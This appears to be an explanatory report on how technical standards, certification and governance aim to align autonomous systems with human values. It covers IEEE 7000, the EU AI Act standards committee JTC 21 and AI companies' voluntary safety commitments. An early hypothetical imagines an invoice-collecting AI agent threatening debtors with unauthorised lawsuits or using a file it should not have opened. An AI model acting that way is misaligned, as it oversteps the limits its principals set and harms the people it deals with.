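# Technical Standards and Governance as a Means of Aligning Autonomous Systems with Human Values

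## From ethical principles to standards

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a task. It is value-aligned if its behaviour accords with the values of the people it serves and affects. Since 2016, engineers, standards bodies and lawmakers have tried to secure value alignment roughly as regulators secure airliner safety, by writing requirements, testing systems against them, certifying those that pass and penalising anyone who ignores the results. This work runs alongside technical alignment research, which studies how to train AI systems to have intended goals and behaviour, and how to tell whether they do.

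In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that people who use a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire". Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, quote Wiener and argue that AI raises new problems, even though bridges and street plans also embody values. Unlike a hammer, an AI system responds to its surroundings, learns for itself how to act in different situations, and sometimes surprises its designers. Designers can therefore build a richer set of values into it, but they can also get those values wrong in more ways.

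A driverless car's passenger wants to arrive soon, a cyclist wants room, and a child at the kerb needs the car to anticipate that they might run. The car trades these interests off at every junction, whether or not anybody has specified how. *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) calls such cars moral agents by default. It also cites a survey whose respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers for the greater good and wanted other people to buy them, but would rather ride in a car that protects its passengers at all costs. So "the values of the people" may not be consistent even within one person.

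Much the same problem arises with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Suppose a small firm asks one to recover its unpaid invoices. The agent could recover the money by sending polite reminders, but it could also do so by threatening customers with lawsuits that nobody authorised, or by taking a debtor's home address from a file that it could open but should not have.

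The claim at issue is that alignment of this sort can be specified, checked and enforced. One can accept any part of this claim and still doubt the next. Specifying alignment means writing down what the car or the agent has to do, in terms that two engineers would interpret the same way. Checking it means that somebody other than the maker can find out whether the system does it. Enforcing it means that a maker who fails loses something, such as a licence, a contract or money.

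### Standards, assessment and certification

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets requirements, methods or definitions for judging a product, process or organisation. Winfield, in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, counts 22,482 standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone, including separate ones for manual and electric toothbrushes. Expert volunteers write most of them. Standards use verbs precisely. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that in European standards "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility.

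Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a requirement is met, whether the maker or an outsider carries it out. Certification is the narrower case in which an independent body states in writing that a product, process or organisation meets a standard, so a maker's own declaration does not count. Governance is the wider arrangement around all this, including the board that can stop a launch and the regulator who can fine the company. Winfield and Jirotka include culture as well as procedure in their definition of ethical governance: "processes, procedures, cultures and values designed to ensure the highest standards of behaviour".

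Standards differ in what an assessor examines. A performance standard specifies what the finished system must achieve, however its makers built it. ISO 13482, which sets safety requirements for personal care robots, is close to this type because the assessor examines the robot itself. A process standard specifies how people must do the work. For example, IEEE 7000, from the engineers' professional body IEEE, sets out steps for a design team to translate stakeholders' values into system requirements. A management-system standard is a process standard for a whole organisation's policies, roles, records and reviews. ISO 9001, on quality management, is a familiar example.

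Performance standards and process standards are not interchangeable. A performance test shows how a driverless car behaves, but only in the situations the testers thought of. A certificate for the design process shows that the team consulted people, kept records and traced each requirement to a reason, but the car may still drive badly. Process standards are nonetheless easier to write for AI in general. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis, so a standard that covers every kind of AI can require risk management and documentation but has to leave numerical limits to each sector.

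Most standards are voluntary. No law requires a new networked product to use the WiFi standard, though one that didn't would sell very little. A standard becomes effectively mandatory when an authority refuses to license systems that don't comply, which Winfield expects to happen mainly for safety. Without such a rule, governments can still require their suppliers to comply, and buyers may prefer products that do. Harmonised standards in European law fall between voluntary and mandatory, because a company may ignore one but must then prove by other means that it obeys the law.

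### From principles to the P7000 projects

Ethical principles for robotics and AI came before the standards. In December 2017, Winfield informally surveyed these principles and found ten sets, beginning with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Seven of the ten had appeared that year. The sets largely agreed that robots and AIs should do no harm, be free of bias and deception, respect dignity and privacy, and be transparent, and that humans should remain responsible.

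In April 2016 the British Standards Institution published BS 8611, a non-binding guide to the ethical design of robots. Winfield calls it almost certainly the first explicit ethical standard in robotics. He says "explicit" because he thinks every standard implicitly carries some ethical principle, if only that products should not hurt people. BS 8611 lists 20 hazards, including deception, addiction and loss of employment, in four categories: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. For each hazard, it suggests ways to reduce the risk and to verify that the risk has been reduced.

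In the same month, the IEEE Standards Association launched its Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems. Konstantinos Karachalios, who led the association, wrote in its *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development* that the initiative was meant to get past both fear and uncritical admiration of the technology, and to show that attention to ethical values would help innovation. IEEE had had a code of ethics for its members for decades. Karachalios argued that a code gives direction to a person, but an engineer working on a design also needs a method for finding out what users and bystanders value.

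The Initiative's first deliverable was a book-length discussion document, *Ethically Aligned Design*. More than 100 contributors wrote the first version, which set out over 80 issues with candidate recommendations and invited the public to object. By the second edition there were 13 committees and more than 100 issues, on subjects from personal data to autonomous weapons, and Winfield puts the number of volunteers above 1,000. The second deliverable was the P7000 series of proposed standards, where the P marks a project still in draft. Winfield lists 14 working groups. P7000 dealt with ethical concerns during design, P7003 with algorithmic bias, P7009 with fail-safe design, P7010 with measures of wellbeing and P7011 with rating the trustworthiness of news sources.

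P7001, on transparency, shows how a principle becomes a standard. The principle was that people should always be able to find out why an autonomous system made a decision. The working group, which Winfield chaired, first asked who wants to find out, and identified five audiences: users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the wider public. Their needs differ. An elderly woman with a care robot needs to be able to ask it why it just did something, while an investigator needs a data log from before the accident. The group then began writing measurable levels of transparency for each audience, so that an assessor could grade a system against them.

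IEEE (2021) announced the finished IEEE 7000 in September 2021, more than five years after the Initiative began, and described the standard as "recommended for use".

Winfield and Jirotka connect these efforts in a scheme where ethical principles lead to standards and standards lead to regulation, which they admit is a simplification. They argue that people trust a technology when it brings benefits, is safe and well regulated, and has its accidents properly investigated. Their model is the airliner. Flying is safe partly because of good design, but also largely because of tough certification and public accident investigation. They suggest that driverless cars should have equivalents of the Civil Aviation Authority and the Air Accident Investigation Branch. Software is harder to regulate, because a robot is a physical object that a regulator can define and inspect, while an AI in the cloud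 is less bounded and less visible. In 2018 they thought the spread of such AI made the problem more urgent.

Their argument is about trust, though, and the public can trust a badly aligned system. They call ethical governance necessary but not sufficient for trust. Their 2018 diagnosis, that there were plenty of principles but "little evidence of good practice", does apply to alignment.

### Why good intentions seemed insufficient

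Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that developers may not build good systems even if they sincerely hold good principles. The paper compares AI with medicine, the profession where ethical principles have had the most success. By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI, and these had converged on something close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that this resemblance is misleading because medicine has four supports that AI development lacks.

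First, medicine has a common aim. Doctors disagree about what health is, but they and their patients want broadly the same thing, and the law gives doctors a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient. Companies and their staff owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders, and the person whom a system scores, films or drives past may not even be a customer. Ethical decisions in AI development therefore become a competition between interests, rather than the more cooperative search they are in medicine.

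Medicine also has a long, often grim history of working out what a good doctor does. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no such shared history. They work in large teams, often far from the people their decisions affect, on systems that no single member fully understands.

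Hospitals have ethics committees, precedents and institutional policies, so doctors seldom reason directly from a principle. A developer told to be fair, by contrast, has to work out what fairness is, and honest people disagree about that in ways that lead to different software. Mittelstadt concludes that consensus on a principle does not extend to the requirements people derive from it. Each step of translation involves a new choice and needs its own justification. Methods for building values into design existed in 2019, but researchers had mostly tried them in universities.

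Finally, software developers are less accountable than doctors. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice and lose the licence to practise. IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the two big professional bodies in computing, can expel a member, but that person can still write software. Mittelstadt argues that without sanctions, the principles risk giving false assurance. Mittelstadt's proposals include independent ethical auditing, licences for developers of high-risk AI, and a shift of attention from unethical individuals to unethical organisations.

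Some parts of Mittelstadt's argument have held up better than others. IEEE 7000 is at least a candidate for the method he said was missing, and the European Union and California now put legal duties on the developers of the most capable models. Mittelstadt allowed for this possibility, writing that if strong regulation with duties to users ever emerged from AI ethics, the principled approach would deserve to be called a success. His contrast between medicine and AI development over common aims holds up best, since a firm that builds an AI agent still answers to its owners. The failures of medicine also support his case. Doctors with excellent principles have done terrible things, and the codes and review boards came after those disasters, when people had stopped relying on the principles.

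### An experiment on a code of ethics

Mittelstadt argues from analogy, and it would be more direct to observe developers who have been given a set of principles. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) came close to this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer, then read 11 short dilemmas, most adapted from questions that programmers had posted online and from an earlier study of business students. For each dilemma, they chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

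The researchers randomly assigned participants to read one of two descriptions of the company. One group (34 students and 56 professionals) read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of its culture. The other (29 students and 49 professionals) read that the backbone was the ACM Code of Ethics, saw a short version of the code and had a link to the full text. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups' answers to any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. Excluding the few students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result.

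How much should this move anyone? Only a little, for reasons that lie in the design.

The control group had also read that the company prized strong ethics, so the experiment measured what the text of a code of ethics adds to a general appeal. On some dilemmas it could add little. For example, only one of the 63 students across both groups chose to take the company's source code home on a personal drive. On the dilemma about collecting user data, 8 of 29 students with the code of ethics and 15 of 34 without it picked the first option, but with such small groups this gap of about 16 percentage points was not statistically significant. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge the sample size and that they recorded intentions rather than actions. The experiment found no large effect from merely giving people a code of ethics. That agrees with a meta-analysis Mittelstadt cites, in which codes affected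 unethical behaviour only when organisations embedded them in their culture and actively enforced them.

### The record of voluntary commitments

In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 leading AI companies, on matters such as adversarial testing, security and public reporting; Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence of each in the company's own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on the security of model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

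These scores measure disclosure. A company that guards its weights well but doesn't say so gets no credit, though it may have good reason to keep quiet. Other marks were generous. Several companies earned full credit for watermarking audio and images because they made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also found the promises vague. They ask what would count as satisfactory "protecting children", and the two researchers who scored every item separately agreed on only about 76% of them before discussion.

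At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, twenty companies made more specific promises. They undertook to publish safety frameworks, to define intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. By November 2025, eight of the twenty had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks against risk management practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A young industry was bound to score low against such a demanding standard. Their criticism that vague wording makes it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its commitments is more revealing than the scores.

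Companies can also change their commitments after publishing them. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of these frameworks line by line. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The revisions also added 173 new commitments, and including these lowers the share to a little under half. Where companies published an account of their changes, a reader could not fully identify 64% of the changes from that account, or 30% on a more lenient reading. The exact percentages deserve some caution because language models did much of the coding and all of the independent checking, and the study has no comparison with other industries.

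The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies and gave none higher than a C+, records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approach their own red lines. The institute campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, and grades are opinions, but the companies' documents show the retreat from these pledges. Some of the companies made a pause conditional on what competitors do. This need not be bad faith, since a company may sincerely want to stop and reasonably fear that stopping alone would only hand the lead to a rival. In that case, it needs a rule that binds the rival as well.

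AI companies' newest promises include submitting to checks, though these checks remain voluntary. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports a deadline of 31 December for hiring the auditors. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body to test advanced models before deployment.

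### What professional culture still contributes

Character and culture still matter. Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet a performance standard with a numerical limit, a test and a regulator. The company's software detected the test and cut emissions while it lasted, but on the road the cars polluted well above the legal limit. McNamara and colleagues recount that engineers objected to their managers but did not go to the authorities. A standard works only where enough of the people who apply it are trying to meet its purpose, because the others will find ways to pass the test without meeting that purpose.

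Winfield and Jirotka ask organisations to publish a code of conduct with a channel for whistleblowers, train everyone in ethics, assess the ethical risks of new products, and be open about how they do these things. They also ask senior managers to be sincere about ethics, though they concede this is hard to prove. The experiment on the ACM code hints that a vivid case may teach students something that a list of principles does not. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write test-evading software, and students who did not mention it were more willing. But the experiment did not randomly assign who knew about the scandal, so those who did may simply have been the students who already cared about ethics.

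The reply is right, but it isn't a reason to rely on good intentions instead. Volkswagen's engineers seem to have had some good intentions, but they lacked a safe way to act on them. A standard can require a protected reporting channel, and an auditor can inspect it. Enforcement also worked eventually, costing the company about $30 billion. Standards reduce the public's need to rely on good faith, but they don't eliminate it.

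### From a value to an enforced requirement

Bisconti and Galisai observe that a requirement that exists only in law remains a general principle until somebody breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks. For example, if the value is that a driverless car should not endanger pedestrians, somebody has to decide who helps write the standard, and whether that includes pedestrians. Engineers have to turn the value into design requirements, such as slowing down where a parked van hides the pavement. They then have to specify how much slower, at what distance and in what light, so that testers can agree on whether the car complied. The developer must produce evidence that it does, and an outsider with enough access and independence must examine that evidence. An authority has to set consequences for failure. Once the car is on the road, someone has to watch for situations that nobody foresaw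 and revise the requirement when they occur. The firm with the unpaid invoices needs the same work done for its agent, starting with a decision about whether the debtors get a say in the standard.

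## Deciding who writes the standard and whose values it carries

Suppose a committee is drafting a standard for agents that collect unpaid invoices and must decide how hard an agent may press a debtor. The creditor wants daily reminders. A debtor who has just lost a job wants a month without contact, and a debt charity wants the agent to hand over to a human as soon as anyone mentions illness. They could all agree on how the agent works and still disagree about this clause, so more engineering won't settle it. The committee can pick the answer it thinks morally right, or it can look for a procedure that everyone accepts, including those who don't get the rule they wanted.

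### Fair procedure when people disagree

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued for the procedural route in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). People hold different moral and religious views, often for decent reasons. Even a designer who had found the true moral theory could not prove it to everyone's satisfaction, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing some people's values on the rest. Gabriel therefore wants fair principles, which people with different moral views could endorse.

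One option is to base the standard on values that different traditions already share, most likely human rights. Such a standard would forbid the invoice agent from threatening or humiliating anyone, but it would hardly help decide whether the agent should send reminders daily or weekly. Gabriel also considers John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. Someone who might turn out to be either the creditor or the debtor has a reason to protect both. But nobody can actually forget their own position, so a drafter has to guess what people behind the veil would choose. Voting and public deliberation use people's actual opinions, but someone must first decide who gets a vote, and a majority may be willing to treat a minority badly.

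*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against making human preferences the target of alignment at all, because preferences leave out much of what people value and some values can't easily be compared on a single scale. It proposes that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, and that the people with a stake in the role should negotiate those norms. We judge human debt collectors in much the same way. We expect them to recover money within limits acceptable to both creditors and debtors, rather than to maximise the combined satisfaction of the two.

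This comes close to describing a technical standard, which is also a negotiated document about how something should do its job. The negotiation is the weak point, because a firm that can manage without a standard has more leverage than a debtor who needs one, and the resulting deal may reflect little except that leverage. So a standards committee can use these arguments to justify its authority only if affected people have a real say in it, money doesn't buy extra influence, and those people can see what the committee decided on their behalf.

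### How committees are composed and reach agreement

Standards bodies work by consensus, which they define as general agreement without sustained opposition on important points from any significant interest. Consensus does not require unanimity, but a determined minority can slow or reshape a draft if it takes part in the drafting and the others regard it as significant.

The P7000 working groups were open to any interested volunteer. Members took part as individuals, without a mandate from an employer or a country, though IEEE's rules require them to disclose who employs them or pays for their participation. A separate group then ballots on the draft, which needs approval from three quarters of those voting for or against. Open membership doesn't make the working groups representative. The people who join have spare time, good English and an existing interest in the subject, and no constituency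 chose them or can remove them.

CEN and CENELEC, which set European standards, are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which is writing the harmonised standards for the EU's AI Act. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, describes how companies take part. A company pays a membership fee to a national body and joins its "mirror committee", which settles the national position. Experts in JTC 21's working groups draft the standards and speak for themselves and their employers. The national delegations take the strategic decisions and vote on the drafts.

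Stakeholders in any member country can comment on a draft standard during the public enquiry, even if they don't belong to their national standards body, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). For the AI standards, however, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that if the enquiry's outcome is positive, they will skip the formal vote that normally follows, publish the standard and address the comments in its next version. They call the measure exceptional and temporary. But outsiders have only this one formal opportunity to object, and they may not get an answer until after companies have started using the standard.

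The European process has a stronger formal claim to represent the public than IEEE's because every country has a delegation, but a multinational can join the national body of each country where it has a branch. A small firm or charity usually works in only one country and has a single, overstretched expert to send.

### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled one by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people whom other members' posts clearly described as participants, and a few more from conference profiles and similar pages. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and only 13 from civil society. More than half of the corporate members represented European companies, most of which had one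 member each, whereas Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees on the list.

The count has limits, most of which the group admits. It could not confirm every membership, and some members don't advertise theirs. The European Commission (2025) put the number of experts above 200. If the committee had exactly 200 members, the share from corporations and consultancies could range from 39%, if everyone missing from the list worked outside industry, to about 68%, if they all worked in industry. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who reports their membership, but that seems too generous to its method, since consultants look for clients on LinkedIn and so have more reason to list their membership there.

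In its January 2025 answer, the European Commission conceded that industry "still represents the majority of participants". But a year later, in its reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login.

The two figures may not conflict as much as they seem. Corporations made up only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's list, and adding consultants brought the total above half. If the questionnaire let self-employed consultants call themselves independent, that could explain much of the gap. A consultant's independence depends on who the client is, and consultants on JTC 21 do not have to declare that publicly.

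Headcounts matter more in the national committees than in the working groups, because the national committees vote. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees, three of the few whose membership is public. Civil society held 4% of the seats on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must follow the agreed national position but can influence how the committee reaches it.

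Some of the most damaging evidence is anecdotal. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries making much the same point, which looked like consensus even though they all had the same line manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also reported seeing experts from different countries who worked for the same company defend each other's comments. These accounts come from a campaign group's investigation, and several of the witnesses are anonymous. But the committee's own chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the same investigators that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profit groups, however hard those groups try.

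Civil society groups face obstacles well before any vote. *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), which draws on interviews by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, reports that these include time, cost and the need for specialised knowledge. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that getting access to the documents took nine months. An officer on a national AI committee said that about twenty people really kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. With so few people involved, one well-informed campaigner may have more influence than the 9% share suggests, but one full-time corporate standards officer may also have disproportionate influence.

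### A dispute over the word "risk"

One episode suggests that who writes a standard can affect what it requires. ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard for AI edited by a Microsoft employee, treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt 42001 for the Act's requirement on quality management. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that 42001's definition of risk would have let a firm weigh people's rights against its own opportunities and profits.

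The companies didn't get their way, because the European Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for that requirement. After a dispute that delayed the work by over a year, JTC 21 went through the standard line by line to decide where to diverge from it. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that in October 2026 a standard on quality management became the first for the AI Act to be cited in the EU's Official Journal.

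This counts in favour of the European system, because outside review caught a choice of values hidden in a definition. But the reviewers' comparison was unusually easy, since the Act is explicit about whose risks it means. It is much less explicit about fairness. Napolitano points out that another draft, prEN 18283, will help determine how companies test AI systems for bias and what counts as fair. If that draft favours one reasonable conception of fairness over another, the Commission may have no legal grounds to object.

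### The European Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The campaigners asked for experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, minutes and working documents to be made public, and for a better balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened case 1974/2025/MIK that September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions for the Commission. She noted that the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also found it hard to reconcile recent case law with the Commission's statement to the campaigners that it was not responsible for what standards bodies produce or how they produce it.

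In its February 2026 reply, the European Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after drafting. It issues the request for standards, receives a progress report every six months and reviews the final text before citing it. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can still object formally. The Commission said it may not dictate technical content, because standardisation is a private activity based on consensus.

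It argued that, on balance, a central role for companies is reasonable because industry has the technical knowledge and will be the main user of the standards. It also listed what it does to include other groups. EU law recognises four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers, and all four follow JTC 21. Small Business Standards convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade unions lead a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body has experts in every working group. Other groups, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights, also take part.

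On secrecy, the Commission said it held no documents showing who the experts worked for, since the committee's platform lists only the national body that appointed each one. It defended the confidentiality rules as the internal affair of private organisations. It also quoted more of their code of conduct than Corporate Europe Observatory did. In the fuller text, the ban on revealing who said what covers information left out of the official minutes, and a participant can waive it. The Commission refused to release preparatory documents, saying this would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It said outsiders can see and criticise a draft during the public enquiry.

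The complainant also wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that such a rule would expel every company that makes AI. That is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but not against the more modest demand that people disclose them. IEEE has both company engineers and disclosure.

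Anjinho seems to have seen the same gap. In April 2026, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors the work but wrote that important issues remained, above all transparency. She asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more transparency.

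The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to her case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, its review of the finished standards was meaningful, and it was working to involve more of civil society. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it had to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The public announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), led with that request.

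The Commission met its legal duties, and the complaint that it had taken no responsibility for the process failed. But the Ombudsman supervises EU institutions, not private bodies like CEN and CENELEC, so her decision does not show that JTC 21 is a fair forum for settling disagreements about values. Her suggestions are also not binding.

### Paying to read the rules

CEN and CENELEC sell their standards through the national bodies, and the income helps fund the system. Charging is tolerable for a standard on screw threads but much odder for one on how a recruitment system must treat applicants, because a rejected applicant would have to buy the standard to find out whether the employer's software met it.

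Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged the practice after the Commission refused them copies of harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. On 5 March 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled in their favour. The Court had already held in 2016, in a case about building materials, that harmonised standards form part of EU law, because a product that follows one is presumed to meet the law. In 2024 it added that people must have free access to the law, and that this creates an overriding public interest in disclosing the requested standards.

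The European Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but reads the ruling narrowly. A standard has legal effects only once the Official Journal cites it, so the Commission treats drafts, minutes and experts' contributions as outside the ruling. Anjinho noted in April that the Court took no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. On the Commission's reading, the public has been entitled to the quality management standard since October 2026, but is not yet entitled to the bias standard, which is still a draft and where the harder choices about fairness are still open.

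Organisations can make their standards free to read, as IEEE does with IEEE 7000 and several related standards. However, reading a finished standard lets people object only after it has been written. A debtor who can download the rules on invoice agents is better informed than one who can't, but has had no more say in writing them.

### Funded seats, open minutes or legislation

Funding civil society is the most direct way to bring in the missing voices. The EU already does this on a small scale. According to the European Commission, its grants average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation, €833,000 for the environmental one, €366,000 for the trade unions and €1.65 million for small businesses. These grants cover work on all standards, not just AI. The four organisations also have no vote, so more money at European level would improve their arguments but leave the decisions with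 national committees. Paying for seats on those committees would probably achieve more per euro, especially where civil society has two of 89 members.

The Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the current rules on standardisation (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). Part of the aim is to give smaller companies more representation, according to *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026). That would dilute the largest firms' influence, but small companies that sell AI also have a commercial interest in the standards.

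Publishing minutes and affiliations costs far less. On the first day, it would have revealed the seven colleagues who shared a manager, and it would let outsiders trace a clause to whoever proposed it. The drawbacks are that experts may speak less frankly in public and standards bodies would lose some control over material they sell, but neither is a reason to hide who employs the experts. However, publication doesn't add anyone to the committee, so an unbalanced committee could continue as before.

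The most ambitious remedy is to take choices about values away from committees altogether. *For a standardisation governance act* (BEUC, 2024) takes a step in this direction by asking for laws substantive enough to leave standards bodies little discretion over what the laws mean. It would have the Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board check that a proposed law doesn't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. This is the most legitimate of the proposals, because voters can remove legislators. It also fits Gabriel's argument, since a parliament is an actual, though flawed, procedure for people who disagree.

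Legislators often leave words vague because they cannot agree on more precise ones. The AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable" and leaves others to work out what that means. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation told Corporate Europe Observatory that private organisations should not make decisions about fundamental rights, but she also granted that a law containing every technical detail would be even more complex. A sensible division would have legislators decide whose interests count and which harms are unacceptable whatever the benefit, while committees decide how to measure and test.

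That division depends on someone recognising a choice about values when it is expressed in technical language. The international committee had used its definition of risk for years, and according to the expert who sat on both committees, nobody there challenged it until JTC 21 had to compare it with a law. Funded seats and open minutes would help even if legislators took back the large questions, because more people could notice the next such definition before a vote.

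## Turning stakeholders' values into design requirements

IEEE 7000 avoids most arguments over values by leaving the choice of values to each design team. It explains how a team should work out whether, for example, privacy matters more than convenience for its own system, but doesn't rank the two itself. ISO (2022) has since adopted the standard internationally as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000.

*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes how students in Vienna analysed a fashion retailer's plan to track older customers' locations inside its shop. Spiekermann and Winkler both belonged to the working group that wrote IEEE 7000, Spiekermann as its vice-chair, and they call the standard's underlying method value-based engineering.

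Its main ancestor is value sensitive design, developed in the 1990s. Designers using it move back and forth between clarifying what a value means, studying the people a system affects, and examining how the technology supports or harms the value. The approach has produced more than 200 case studies, but Spiekermann and Winkler complain that it gives a company no fixed sequence of steps. In an earlier overview, *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), they say they add a detailed route from values to system requirements, as well as ethical theories to guide the search for values.

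### Preparing the organisation and describing the system

A company that wants to comply with IEEE 7000 must be ready to involve a wide group of stakeholders, run the project openly, commit to quality, and give the work enough time and money. Its top managers must also be dedicated to ethical values.

The company appoints a Value Lead, who knows some moral philosophy and engineering and guides the others through the process. Managers, product staff and developers all have to take part, so the Value Lead is explicitly not "the person in charge of ethics".

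The team then describes what the system does, who uses it, where the data goes and which other firms supply parts of it. Spiekermann and Winkler's 2020 overview illustrates this with a telemedicine start-up whose doctors would see patients by video and refer them to highly rated specialists. The start-up planned to store health records with a cloud company. If hackers broke into the cloud, patients would blame the start-up, so the analysis had to include the cloud company.

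The start-up's list of 20 stakeholders included students who might want a sick note on exam day, and young doctors without the reputation to earn a good rating. The retailer's list would include sales staff as well as customers, since the tracker could also show a manager how quickly each assistant responds.

The setting can change what a value requires. The same overview describes a hypothetical household robot that must always tell the truth. If the family is hiding a dissident from an oppressive regime and the police come to the door, the robot will answer their questions honestly.

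### Asking what the system would do to people

The team and stakeholder representatives next answer three questions, each drawn from a moral theory. The utilitarian question is what values the system would help or harm if many people used it. The question from virtue ethics is how long-term use would affect people's characters. The question from duty ethics is which of the team members' own principles are both affected by the system and important enough to preserve in society. Where the local culture has another ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on it.

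In the shop, stakeholders might answer the first question by mentioning faster service and unwanted surveillance. In response to the second, someone might ask whether assistants will stop noticing a confused customer who hasn't pressed a button. For the third, they might propose the principle that nobody should follow a person around without telling them.

Value Leads have to keep ready-made lists of principles out of this discussion, and Spiekermann and Winkler use the retailer's case to show why. One group of students read a list that included privacy, then named privacy as the tracker's most important ethical challenge. Another group read no list but visited the shop and talked to older customers. They concluded that helpfulness was the most important value the tracker could offer, and that privacy became secondary for these customers if they got help in return for their location data.

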